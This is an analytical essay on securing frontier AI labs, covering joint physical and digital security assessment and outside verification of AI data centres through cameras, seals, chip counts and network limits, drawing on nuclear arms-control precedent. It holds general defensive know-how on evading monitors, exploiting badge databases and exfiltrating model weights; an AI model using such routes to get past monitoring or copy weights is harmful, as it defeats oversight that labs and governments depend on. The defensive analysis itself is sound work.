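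A flaw in a digital system can compromise physical security. In 2018 Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported that David Tomaschik, a Google engineer, had found a flaw in the electronic door system at the company's Sunnyvale offices. From the network, he could open doors without a card, stop colleagues from opening them, and leave no record of what he had done. Google had no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw.

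*Evil Twins, Eavesdropping, and Password Cracking* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior, describes how testers used physical access to attack the department's wireless networks. They carried small devices, each costing less than $200, in backpacks and purses into areas open to visitors. They intercepted and decrypted wireless traffic at several bureaus, and neither the guards nor the computer security staff noticed. Companies rarely publish tests like this, so there is little to compare it with. The test also doesn't show that separate assessments would have missed the weakness, since a good network assessor could have found the weak wireless settings remotely.

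The claim that assessors of physical or digital security take the other as given is the least certain of the four. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines both for the same certificate, but usually checks the controls one at a time. The auditor could therefore approve a good lock and a good password policy without asking whether someone with the right password can open the lock. RAND's SL3 benchmark has a similar gap. It lists penetration tests of the building and advanced red-teaming as separate items, so a laboratory could do both without anyone trying to use physical access to break into its computer systems, or the reverse.

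### Who can change the badge database

The server-room door opens for any card number on a list. The list is in a database on an ordinary server, which the facilities department may run.

The physical assessor tests the card reader with a valid card and a cancelled one, and compares a sample of log entries with the list of people allowed to enter. She finds no errors, but she took that list from the database without checking that it was correct.

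The network assessor focuses on the systems that store weights and code. The badge server stores neither, so the laboratory treats it as a building system and has left it out of her scope.

If separate teams assess physical and digital security, both may fail to ask who can alter the list of people allowed through a door. Those who can might include two facilities managers, an IT administrator who can reset their passwords, the personnel software that adds new employees automatically, and the supplier's support staff. If any of them adds a name, that person can open the door without setting off an alarm, and the log will record an authorised entry.

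Suppose the physical assessor estimates that a stranger has a 2 percent chance of getting into the server room, assuming the list of authorized cards is correct. If an intruder has a 20 percent chance of altering that list, and someone with a working card has a 90 percent chance of reaching the room, the intruder has an 18 percent chance of getting in this way. A stronger door would not lower that chance, because it would still open for a working card. Reducing the chance of altering the list to 2 percent would lower the 18 percent to 1.8 percent.

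RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A laboratory might count a lock, a guard who checks faces against photographs on a screen, and an entry log as three layers, even if all three rely on the same badge database and so are not independent.

Assessors could test the link between digital and physical security by comparing the working list of access cards with the list that managers approved on paper. They could then ask an employee who should have no control over the working list to try to add a test card to it. If he succeeds, a tester would take the card to the door to see whether anybody stops her.

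### The record of known losses

Sceptics can point out that most known losses and intrusions at AI companies came over a network or from insiders with valid access. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's files through his own account. On this view, a laboratory with a limited budget should spend it on software and on monitoring what employees do with data, because physical security would prevent few of the losses that occur.

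Recent expert advice partly supports this objection. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked ten areas as most important, and none of them concerns guards, doors or buildings. Two concern hardware that would protect weights even from someone who controls the machine. One of these is confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step. If it works well enough, an intruder who reaches a server will gain much less, so securing the room around it will matter less.

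But the record of known losses is incomplete. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, and that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents. Physical intrusions may be especially easy to miss. Investigators can often search network logs after an attack, but a hidden device may leave no trace until somebody finds it. The record therefore probably undercounts physical attacks, though nobody knows by how much.

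The record also contains little information about the most capable attackers. RAND identifies eight of its 38 attack vectors that many companies may not have considered, because they matter only when defending against leading state agencies. A list of incidents involving mostly criminals and dishonest employees would tend to omit these vectors.

Some attacks that count as digital or insider attacks also had a physical component. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where a helper in the United States looks after company laptops that workers abroad control remotely, so that their logins are valid and come from an American address. Making new employees collect their laptops in person, with an identity check, would expose many such workers, but a network assessor might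 never suggest it.

The objection is a good reason to spend most of the money on digital security. It is a weaker reason to keep the remaining physical work separate, because a laboratory could choose to test the doors and cameras that its network depends on.

### Damage without theft

A record of thefts leaves out attacks that destroy equipment. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third centre in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to the AP report published by Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted banking and payments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

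AWS groups its data centres into availability zones (AZs) of one or more buildings within a region, so that a service can continue if one zone fails. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026) described the loss as permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

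Most customers in Bahrain had already moved their work elsewhere, because AWS began advising them to do so after the first zone was damaged. Their recovery depended on a digital precaution, keeping a copy in another region, and on whether the same attack could reach both buildings. Someone who checked only the backup settings might have approved a copy in a second Bahraini zone. She would have found the flaw only by also checking where the two sites were and what could destroy both.

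In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the sites contained Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) gives a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October.

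CEOBS, a British organisation that studies the environmental effects of war, also mentions an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October, which some have blamed on Russia. It thinks Starlink equipment was the more likely target, so the incident is weak evidence that saboteurs in Europe are singling out data centres.

No frontier laboratory is known to have lost a model in these attacks, and an assessment can't prevent a drone strike. For laboratories, the attacks mainly matter to decisions about where to build and where to keep copies. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, according to The Times of Israel.

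Keeping more copies of the weights reduces the risk of losing them all but increases the risk of theft. RAND advises laboratories to keep weights on a limited number of systems. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance a year of being destroyed and a separate 1 percent chance of a theft. With copies at three sites, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in a million if the sites fail independently, but the chance of at least one theft rises to about 3 percent. With copies at two sites, the chances are one in 10,000 and about 2 percent, which may be a better compromise.

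An assessor concerned with backups would tend to recommend more copies, while one concerned with theft would recommend fewer. Someone has to weigh these recommendations against each other, and in a joint assessment the people who do so have seen both the sites and the systems.

### Specialists and merged departments

Testing encryption and testing guards require different skills, and people who try to do both may do both badly. Gekker and colleagues consider specialised expertise in assessing AI security to be scarce already. A laboratory that also required its assessors to understand alarms and fences would have even fewer to choose from.

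A joint assessment needs specialists from both fields rather than generalists, and they must work to one plan and have time to test the connections between their findings. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement called purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together during a test. They argue that it produces richer findings than either group would alone, because defenders can learn from each attack immediately. This supports joint assessment only by analogy, since both groups in a purple team may be network specialists.

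Official advice in the United States also favours closer cooperation, usually called convergence. *Security Convergence* (2022), published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), summarises guidance for federal agencies from the Interagency Security Committee, which CISA chairs. The guidance recommends that agencies coordinate information security, physical security, cybersecurity and IT, and includes a model for merging the separate processes they use to manage risk in each.

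The guidance applies to non-military federal buildings and doesn't bind private laboratories. CISA presents it as a "paradigm shift", which suggests that many agencies still handled physical and digital security separately. The summary offers a planning model but no evidence that merged departments suffer fewer intrusions. In a 2019 ASIS Foundation survey of organisations in the United States, Europe and India, only 24 percent had combined physical security and cybersecurity.

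Convergence also concerns how an organisation arranges its own departments, which is separate from how outsiders assess them. A laboratory could keep separate physical and digital security departments and have one team assess both, or merge the departments and still hire separate auditors.

### Widening the scope instead

Another remedy would be to keep the two assessments separate but widen their scope. If the laboratory adds the badge server to the network assessor's list, she can find out, without consulting the physical assessor, who is able to alter it. Tomaschik's discovery at Google supports this approach, because one engineer with network skills found the fault once he looked at the doors.

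This is the most persuasive objection, because the change it proposes would take little effort and would fix the badge-database problem. It works less well when nobody has noticed a connection between the physical and digital systems. Somebody has to know that a cooling supplier's maintenance link shares a cable with the cameras before either assessor can add it to her list. For SL3, RAND advises monitoring and securing the full supply chain, including the air conditioners, but a company can easily regard those as the landlord's responsibility.

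Even with a wider scope, an assessor can also misjudge how serious a fault is. A network assessor who finds a weak password on the badge server may call it minor because the server holds no secrets. The physical assessor could tell her that the server controls the only locked door between the lobby and the model weights.

For a laboratory with one office and rented servers, a wider assessment scope and an afternoon's conversation between the physical and digital security assessors would probably provide most of the benefit of a joint assessment. A laboratory that runs its own data centres has more systems and suppliers, so there are more points where physical and digital security affect each other that nobody has listed. It could add one joint exercise a year and treat anything the exercise finds as a sign that the scope is still too narrow.

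### One report with every weakness

A joint report could be dangerous if it leaked. Separate physical and network reports might describe a weak door and a weak password, but a joint report would explain how to use both to reach the model weights. An intelligence service that obtained it could save months of work. More people would also have a reason to read a joint report, including guards' managers, software engineers and perhaps a landlord.

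Splitting the findings into two reports provides little protection if both are stored in the same folder. Gekker and colleagues propose safeguards that would apply to either one report or two: assessors with security clearance, several levels of disclosure, and strict rules for handling data. They argue that secrecy should not limit the scope of an assessment, especially for high-risk systems. Most readers could receive only the repairs they are responsible for, with the complete attack route shown to a few people.

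The danger is greatest before the laboratory fixes the faults, so assessors could report urgent ones in person and write them up once they are fixed. Some risk would remain, because a description of the site's layout stays useful to an attacker even after every fault is fixed. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes treating details of a laboratory's weight security as sensitive, and this would clearly cover a joint report.

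### What strict sites cost research

A laboratory may also fear that joint assessors will recommend stricter rules for its buildings, which take up researchers' time and may drive some of them to competitors. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and make an employer less attractive. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought that model weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

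Even short delays can add up to a large loss of working time. If 500 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to vestibules, searches and phone lockers, the laboratory loses about 167 hours of work a day, equivalent to almost 21 full-time researchers. Waiting for permission to run an experiment could take far more time. Safety research would slow too, because much of it involves testing the newest models, which a laboratory most wants to restrict. A company that accepted these delays could fall behind rivals that didn't.

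However, assessing a site doesn't commit the laboratory to every possible restriction, and a joint assessment could show which ones it can do without. RAND suggests giving researchers access to weights through more constrained and secure interfaces, which would ease the conflict between security and productivity. If such an interface prevents 480 of the 500 researchers from copying the weights, the laboratory could apply the strictest entry rules to only the other 20. At twenty minutes a day each, they would lose less than one researcher's full working day between them. Two assessors working separately would be less likely to notice this, because neither would examine both the interface and the doors.

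This saving is smaller for algorithmic insights, which the 480 researchers still know and discuss.

IAPS argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be postponed. Joint assessment is therefore most useful during design, when moving a wall or a cable costs little.

### How the answer depends on the attacker

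The case for joint assessment is much stronger against some attackers than others.

| Attacker | Likely routes | What to assess first |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals working remotely | Stolen passwords, unpatched software | The network, including any building system that outsiders can reach |
| An employee | Her own badge and account | Whether badge, video and login records agree, and who can alter them |
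| A foreign intelligence service | Any combination of hacking, recruited staff, suppliers and hidden devices | The crossings, with testers free to combine methods |
| Armed forces or saboteurs | Drones, fire, attacks on the power supply | The distance between sites, the backups and the time needed to recover |

Assessing physical and digital security together matters most against an intelligence service, which has the resources to hack the badge database and also send someone to the building. It also matters for employees, who have both a badge and an account, because an assessor who examines only one kind of security would see only part of what they do. It matters less against a criminal on another continent, who gains little from opening a door remotely because he has nobody to send through it. A laboratory that still has weak passwords should fix those before it pays for a joint exercise.

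RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what it would take to stop such a service. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a joint assessment still helps against employees and weaker agencies, but a good result would not prove that the weights are safe from every state.

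### Evidence that would change minds

Both sides have little data. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same results and whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents. Firms that sell assessments are not neutral on the subject. Dan Lahav, chief executive of one such firm, co-authored RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

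A fair trial of joint assessment would begin with separate physical and digital assessments of a site, each broad enough to include the badge server and similar systems. A joint team would then examine the same site and record any serious fault that both had missed. If the separate assessments were narrower, the trial would show only that narrow assessments miss things, which is already accepted.

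Sceptics of joint assessment should reconsider if joint teams repeatedly reached the weights at sites that had passed separate physical and digital assessments, or if a laboratory disclosed a theft that began with physical entry and was completed through the network. Supporters should reconsider if joint teams found nothing that the separate assessments had missed, or if several years of mandatory incident reports included no attacks that combined physical and digital access. Hardware that made a stolen server useless would also weaken the case for joint assessment as a way to protect weights, though not as a way to protect conversations or keep a site running.

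The trial would need a fair number of sites. If joint teams would find an extra serious fault at one site in five, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one across 14 sites. With only three sites, they would have a 51 percent chance of finding none, and sceptics could wrongly conclude that joint assessment adds nothing.

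## Monitoring of AI sites by outside parties

An outsider checking that a site's owner is keeping a promise cannot assume, as assessors hired by a laboratory usually can, that the owner wants the cameras to work. For example, if two governments agreed to limit AI training, each might want to watch the other's data centres. The attacker to guard against would then be the site's owner, who holds the keys, controls the power supply and has had years to prepare.

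No government is known to monitor another country's AI sites in this way, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear arms control.

### What a distrustful viewer needs to know

Suppose country A watches a door in country B's data centre through a camera. Before A can rely on a picture of a closed door, it needs to know that:

- the picture comes from the agreed camera
- the picture is recent
- no pictures are missing
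- nobody has moved, covered or opened the camera
- someone or something is watching every other exit

When country A uses a camera to monitor an AI site in country B, cryptography can help it detect altered, old or missing pictures. The camera contains a private key, a secret number it uses to sign each picture. A holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone alters a picture, the check fails. To make sure a picture is recent, A can send the camera a random number to include in the data it signs. An old recording cannot contain a number that A had not yet chosen. The camera also numbers its pictures, so if picture 5,012 follows picture 5,010, A knows that one is missing, but not whether B removed it or a power cut caused the gap.

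A valid digital signature shows which camera took a picture, but not where the camera was pointing. Inspectors therefore put the camera in a sealed housing that reveals tampering, and compare its view with a reference picture from the day they installed it. A well-designed housing also erases the camera's signing key if somebody opens it.

Cameras cannot prove that a building has no second door, so inspectors have to compare the building with its plans, preferably during construction, and return whenever the owner alters it.

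In August 2026 ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for ordinary security cameras, announced a standard for proving that video is real, according to its *Future Insights*. Inspectors at an AI site would still have to check where the cameras are and whether they cover every exit.

### Portal monitoring at missile factories

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors monitor the factory around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

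In portal monitoring, the site's owner sends all large goods through a few gates, and inspectors check what passes and patrol the perimeter for other ways out. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry the banned missile or its longest stage. They could measure larger vehicles, X-ray missile canisters and look inside a canister eight times a year, but they did not enter the production halls.

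Even this limited access caused a dispute over secrecy. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how to operate the X-ray machine, and the Soviet side moved some missiles out without a scan. They settled the dispute, and the START treaty of 1991 extended portal monitoring to other missile plants. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, did not include permanent monitoring at factory gates.

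### The IAEA's cameras and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors visit most sites only from time to time, so the agency uses cameras and seals to monitor the sites between visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out.

In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, verified 26,000 seals and carried out 3,136 field verifications. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. In 2022 its safeguards work employed 858 staff, monitored 159 facilities remotely, and had a regular budget of €152 million plus €26 million in extra contributions. That €178 million would buy about 6,000 AI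 chips at €30,000 each, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a similar system for data centres.

The agency's equipment covers most of the needs on country A's list. Its current cameras sign their pictures inside a tamper-indicating housing. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes several other devices:

- a seal that inspectors can check on the spot instead of sending it back to headquarters
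- a laser system that inspectors in Canada used to verify storage casks for spent fuel
- a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a storage area, installed at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024

Inspectors also check buildings against the design information that countries supply. They have been doing this at a fuel plant in Japan while it is being built.

The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance systems, electronic seals and other unattended instruments were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. It attributes this to duplicate equipment and preventive maintenance. However, it calculates the figure from the number of failures per use of a system, so the figure does not show how many hours of video were lost. A few long failures at a sensitive site could matter more than many short ones elsewhere.

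Inspectors also have to review the pictures. Software that recognises objects in them has greatly reduced the time this takes, and the IAEA has authorised it at seven facilities in Canada. The IAEA has no guards to send if a picture shows something wrong. It aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material early enough for governments to react. For weapons-usable uranium, that means within about a month. The agency inspects more often where a country could obtain weapons material quickly.

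### Iran and continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record from a verified count to the present. Suppose inspectors count 100 uranium-enrichment centrifuges on 1 January. If cameras and seals show that nobody has added or removed any since, the inspectors still know the number in June. If the cameras were off for a week in March, the inspectors can count again in June, but they cannot tell whether the owner built another 20 that week and took them elsewhere.

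Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA film places that its ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover, including workshops that made centrifuge parts. From February 2021 Iran withheld the recordings, though most cameras kept running. In June 2022, in a dispute over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. The roughly 40 cameras required by its ordinary agreement stayed in place. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the IAEA would no longer be able to maintain continuity of knowledge.

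The agency later began to reinstall cameras at several sites under an agreement with Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. The new cameras could not recover the missing record, and the IAEA concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had produced. If Iran declared a number, inspectors could confirm only the machines it showed them.

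Israeli and US attacks on Iran between 13 and 24 June 2025 (IAEA, 2026) created another gap in monitoring. In November, Grossi said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but that the status of Iran's enriched uranium still needed urgent attention (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA has asked Iran for a special report on the uranium and updated design information for the damaged sites (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors would then have to check these declarations.

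The case shows how much outside monitoring depends on the owner's consent. Good seals and signatures can reveal tampering with a camera, but they cannot stop a government from ordering its removal. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology cites North Korea as an example of a more complete loss of access. Outsiders now monitor the country through satellite images, traces of gases such as xenon, and seismic measurements.

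### Proposals for AI data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, argues that governments may be able to reach an agreement on AI only if they can verify it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten methods, sorting them into those that need little or no access to the other country, those that need its permission, such as cameras and inspections, and those that depend on rules for hardware.

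*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains the most detailed proposals for physical monitoring. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. Lisa Thiergart later co-led the SL5 task force. In the paper's near-term plan, countries declare where their AI chips are, inspectors visit and check a random sample, and cameras and perimeter controls then show whether chips leave. The plan borrows from START's rules on continuous monitoring.

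The 2025 version of the paper rates each measure for technical feasibility and estimates how long it would take to design and set up.

| Measure | What it involves | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners declare their chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip count | Inspectors check identifiers and count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Cameras inside data centres | Inspectors watch for chips that someone adds, removes or modifies | High | Under 1 year |
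| Perimeter and portal monitoring | Both sides watch goods going in and out | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal | Chips answer servers in known places | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Partial re-running | A trusted site repeats part of a declared computation | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Both sides accept that secrets will not leak from it | Medium | 1 to 6 years |

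A rating of "High" means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. The ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The table is therefore of little use for predicting how soon monitoring might begin, because the ratings assume the political will that was missing when the monitoring of Iran's workshops ended. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI says that camera monitoring could start almost immediately with current technology, but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement because inspectors need physical access.

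Location checks would need less access. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of a query can be at most about 500 kilometres away. That may be enough to identify the country but not the building. The reply also has to come from the right chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their private keys from a well-resourced state that has the chips.

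Researchers have begun to test ways for outside parties to monitor AI sites. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has attached monitoring equipment to racks of AI servers. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a separate draft proposal for how adversaries could verify what happens inside a data centre.

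### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods he compares them with have six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes an international AI agency that would eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. They also note that millions of relevant chips were already in use without any central record.

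A missing chip is hard to find because it gives off no radiation and looks much like other computer equipment. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could ignore vehicles too small to carry a missile, but an AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to check people and bags too.

More chips would also move in and out for legitimate reasons. If a site has 100,000 chips and 5 percent fail each year, about 14 broken chips leave every day. Inspectors would have to record each one and its replacement, or a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

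Sampling would reveal a large diversion but could easily miss a small one. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips are missing, a random sample of 300 identifiers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that belongs to a missing chip. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Ten missing chips hardly matter for limits on very large training runs, unless many sites each lose a few.

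#### What the chips compute

A camera can show that 10,000 chips are in their racks, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose physical measures to narrow this gap. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. They would then use cameras and inspections to check that nobody changed the wiring, without seeing the code.

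The limit works because training across many groups requires much more communication than answering in text. A group that can send one megabyte a second can send 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending one full update of that size would take about 23 days, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates.

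Better methods of distributed training weaken the limit. If a new method reduced the data in each exchange by a factor of 500, the 23 days would fall to a little over an hour. The limit also restricts permitted work, since a group that can answer in text may be unable to handle images or video.

A gap in monitoring could also be more serious at an AI site than at a nuclear site. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second each, 50,000 chips could do this in about 12 days. When the cameras come back on, all the chips may still be there, but someone may have trained a new model. Inspectors who reviewed the recordings once a month, in line with the IAEA's goal for weapons-usable uranium, might discover the gap only after the training had finished.

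#### Weights on a cable

Portal monitoring relies on important items passing through a gate, but model weights can leave through a fibre-optic cable. Sending two terabytes takes less than three minutes at 100 gigabits a second. The original weights stay on the server, so counting chips or drives would not reveal that they had been copied.

Scher and Thiergart say it may be desirable for both sides to monitor network traffic in and out of a data centre, to reduce the risk that someone moves weights improperly. They do not develop the idea in their section on locating chips. A cap on output speed, which RAND's stricter benchmarks include, would slow such a transfer. Both sides would then need to inspect the cables as carefully as the doors.

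### Scrutiny without giving away secrets

Each inspector and each shared feed is another way for secrets to leak, so a laboratory may have good reason to refuse access even if it is keeping its promises. Scher and Thiergart warn that if countries come to need this kind of verification, the code and weights could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

#### Reading rooms and locked-down laptops

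Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that outside auditors work in secure reading rooms modelled on SCIFs, the rooms for classified information that ICD 705 governs. Auditors would leave their phones and belongings outside but have full access to the model inside. As an example, they cite the January 2024 leak of a model from the French company Mistral. Reports suggested that Mistral had shared the full model with other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it.

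Laboratories could respond to such leaks by limiting auditors to sending questions to a model. Volkov and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive, because an auditor who sees only the answers may miss hidden faults. They suggest a cheaper alternative to a room: laptops that have no ports and do little except connect to the laboratory's systems. An auditor could use the screen and keyboard but could not copy files to a drive.

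Both options protect weights better than insights, which an auditor can memorise. Cameras and onlookers can also see the screen of a laptop used outside a secure room. The room costs money to build and maintain, and auditors have to travel to it. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether working in the room would reduce auditors' productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. An audit that takes ten times as long may finish after the laboratory has replaced the model.

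#### RUSI's framework for outside evaluators

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match protection to the type of access outside parties are given. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists six types of access, from sending a model questions to using its internal workings, training data or computing infrastructure. It rates each type against seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work is over. The paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

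For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators should get only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it. This could reduce the number of people who see the weights, since a test that needs only the model's answers would not justify full access. But somebody has to decide in advance what access a test needs, and an evaluator who finds something unexpected may have to stop and ask for more.

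The framework would suit the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host better than treaty inspectors. It covers companies and independent researchers who evaluate closed models, but not government regulators, and it concentrates on cyber and information security. Google supported the project, although Hurel and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Google's.

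#### Limits on a shared camera

A shared camera can be useful even if it shows less than an ordinary security camera. Scher and Thiergart want cameras inside data centres to focus on the chips, because the cameras are mainly meant to reveal whether anyone has added, removed or modified chips. The two sides could limit the pictures further, but each restriction makes some checks harder.

| Limit | What it protects | Remaining cost |
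|---|---|---|
| The camera points only at doors and racks | Screens, whiteboards and conversations | It misses activity outside its view |
| Low resolution | Text and fine details of equipment | Inspectors cannot read chip identifiers and have to visit |
| Pictures arrive after a delay | Current work and staff movements | Inspectors learn of a violation later |
| Software on site sends only a count | Almost everything in the picture | Both sides have to trust the software |

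The last option greatly reduces how much data the feed could carry out of the building. Video at one megabit a second comes to about 11 gigabytes a day. Smuggling out two terabytes of weights would take about six months using the entire feed, but sending a description of a new training method could take less than a second. A four-digit count sent once an hour comes to fewer than 100 bytes a day.

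The two sides would also have to agree on who supplies the camera. The host may fear that the inspectors' camera contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may fear that the host's camera sends false pictures. Inspectors don't always have to own the equipment they use. The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with national authorities, including cameras that those authorities provide.

Random selection can make either arrangement safer. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical cameras, and the host chooses five at random to take apart before both sides install the rest. If five of the ten contain a hidden device, the chance that the host picks none of them is 1 in 252. If only one does, the chance of missing it is 1 in 2. The host also has to recognise a hidden device, which is difficult if the device is part of a chip's design.
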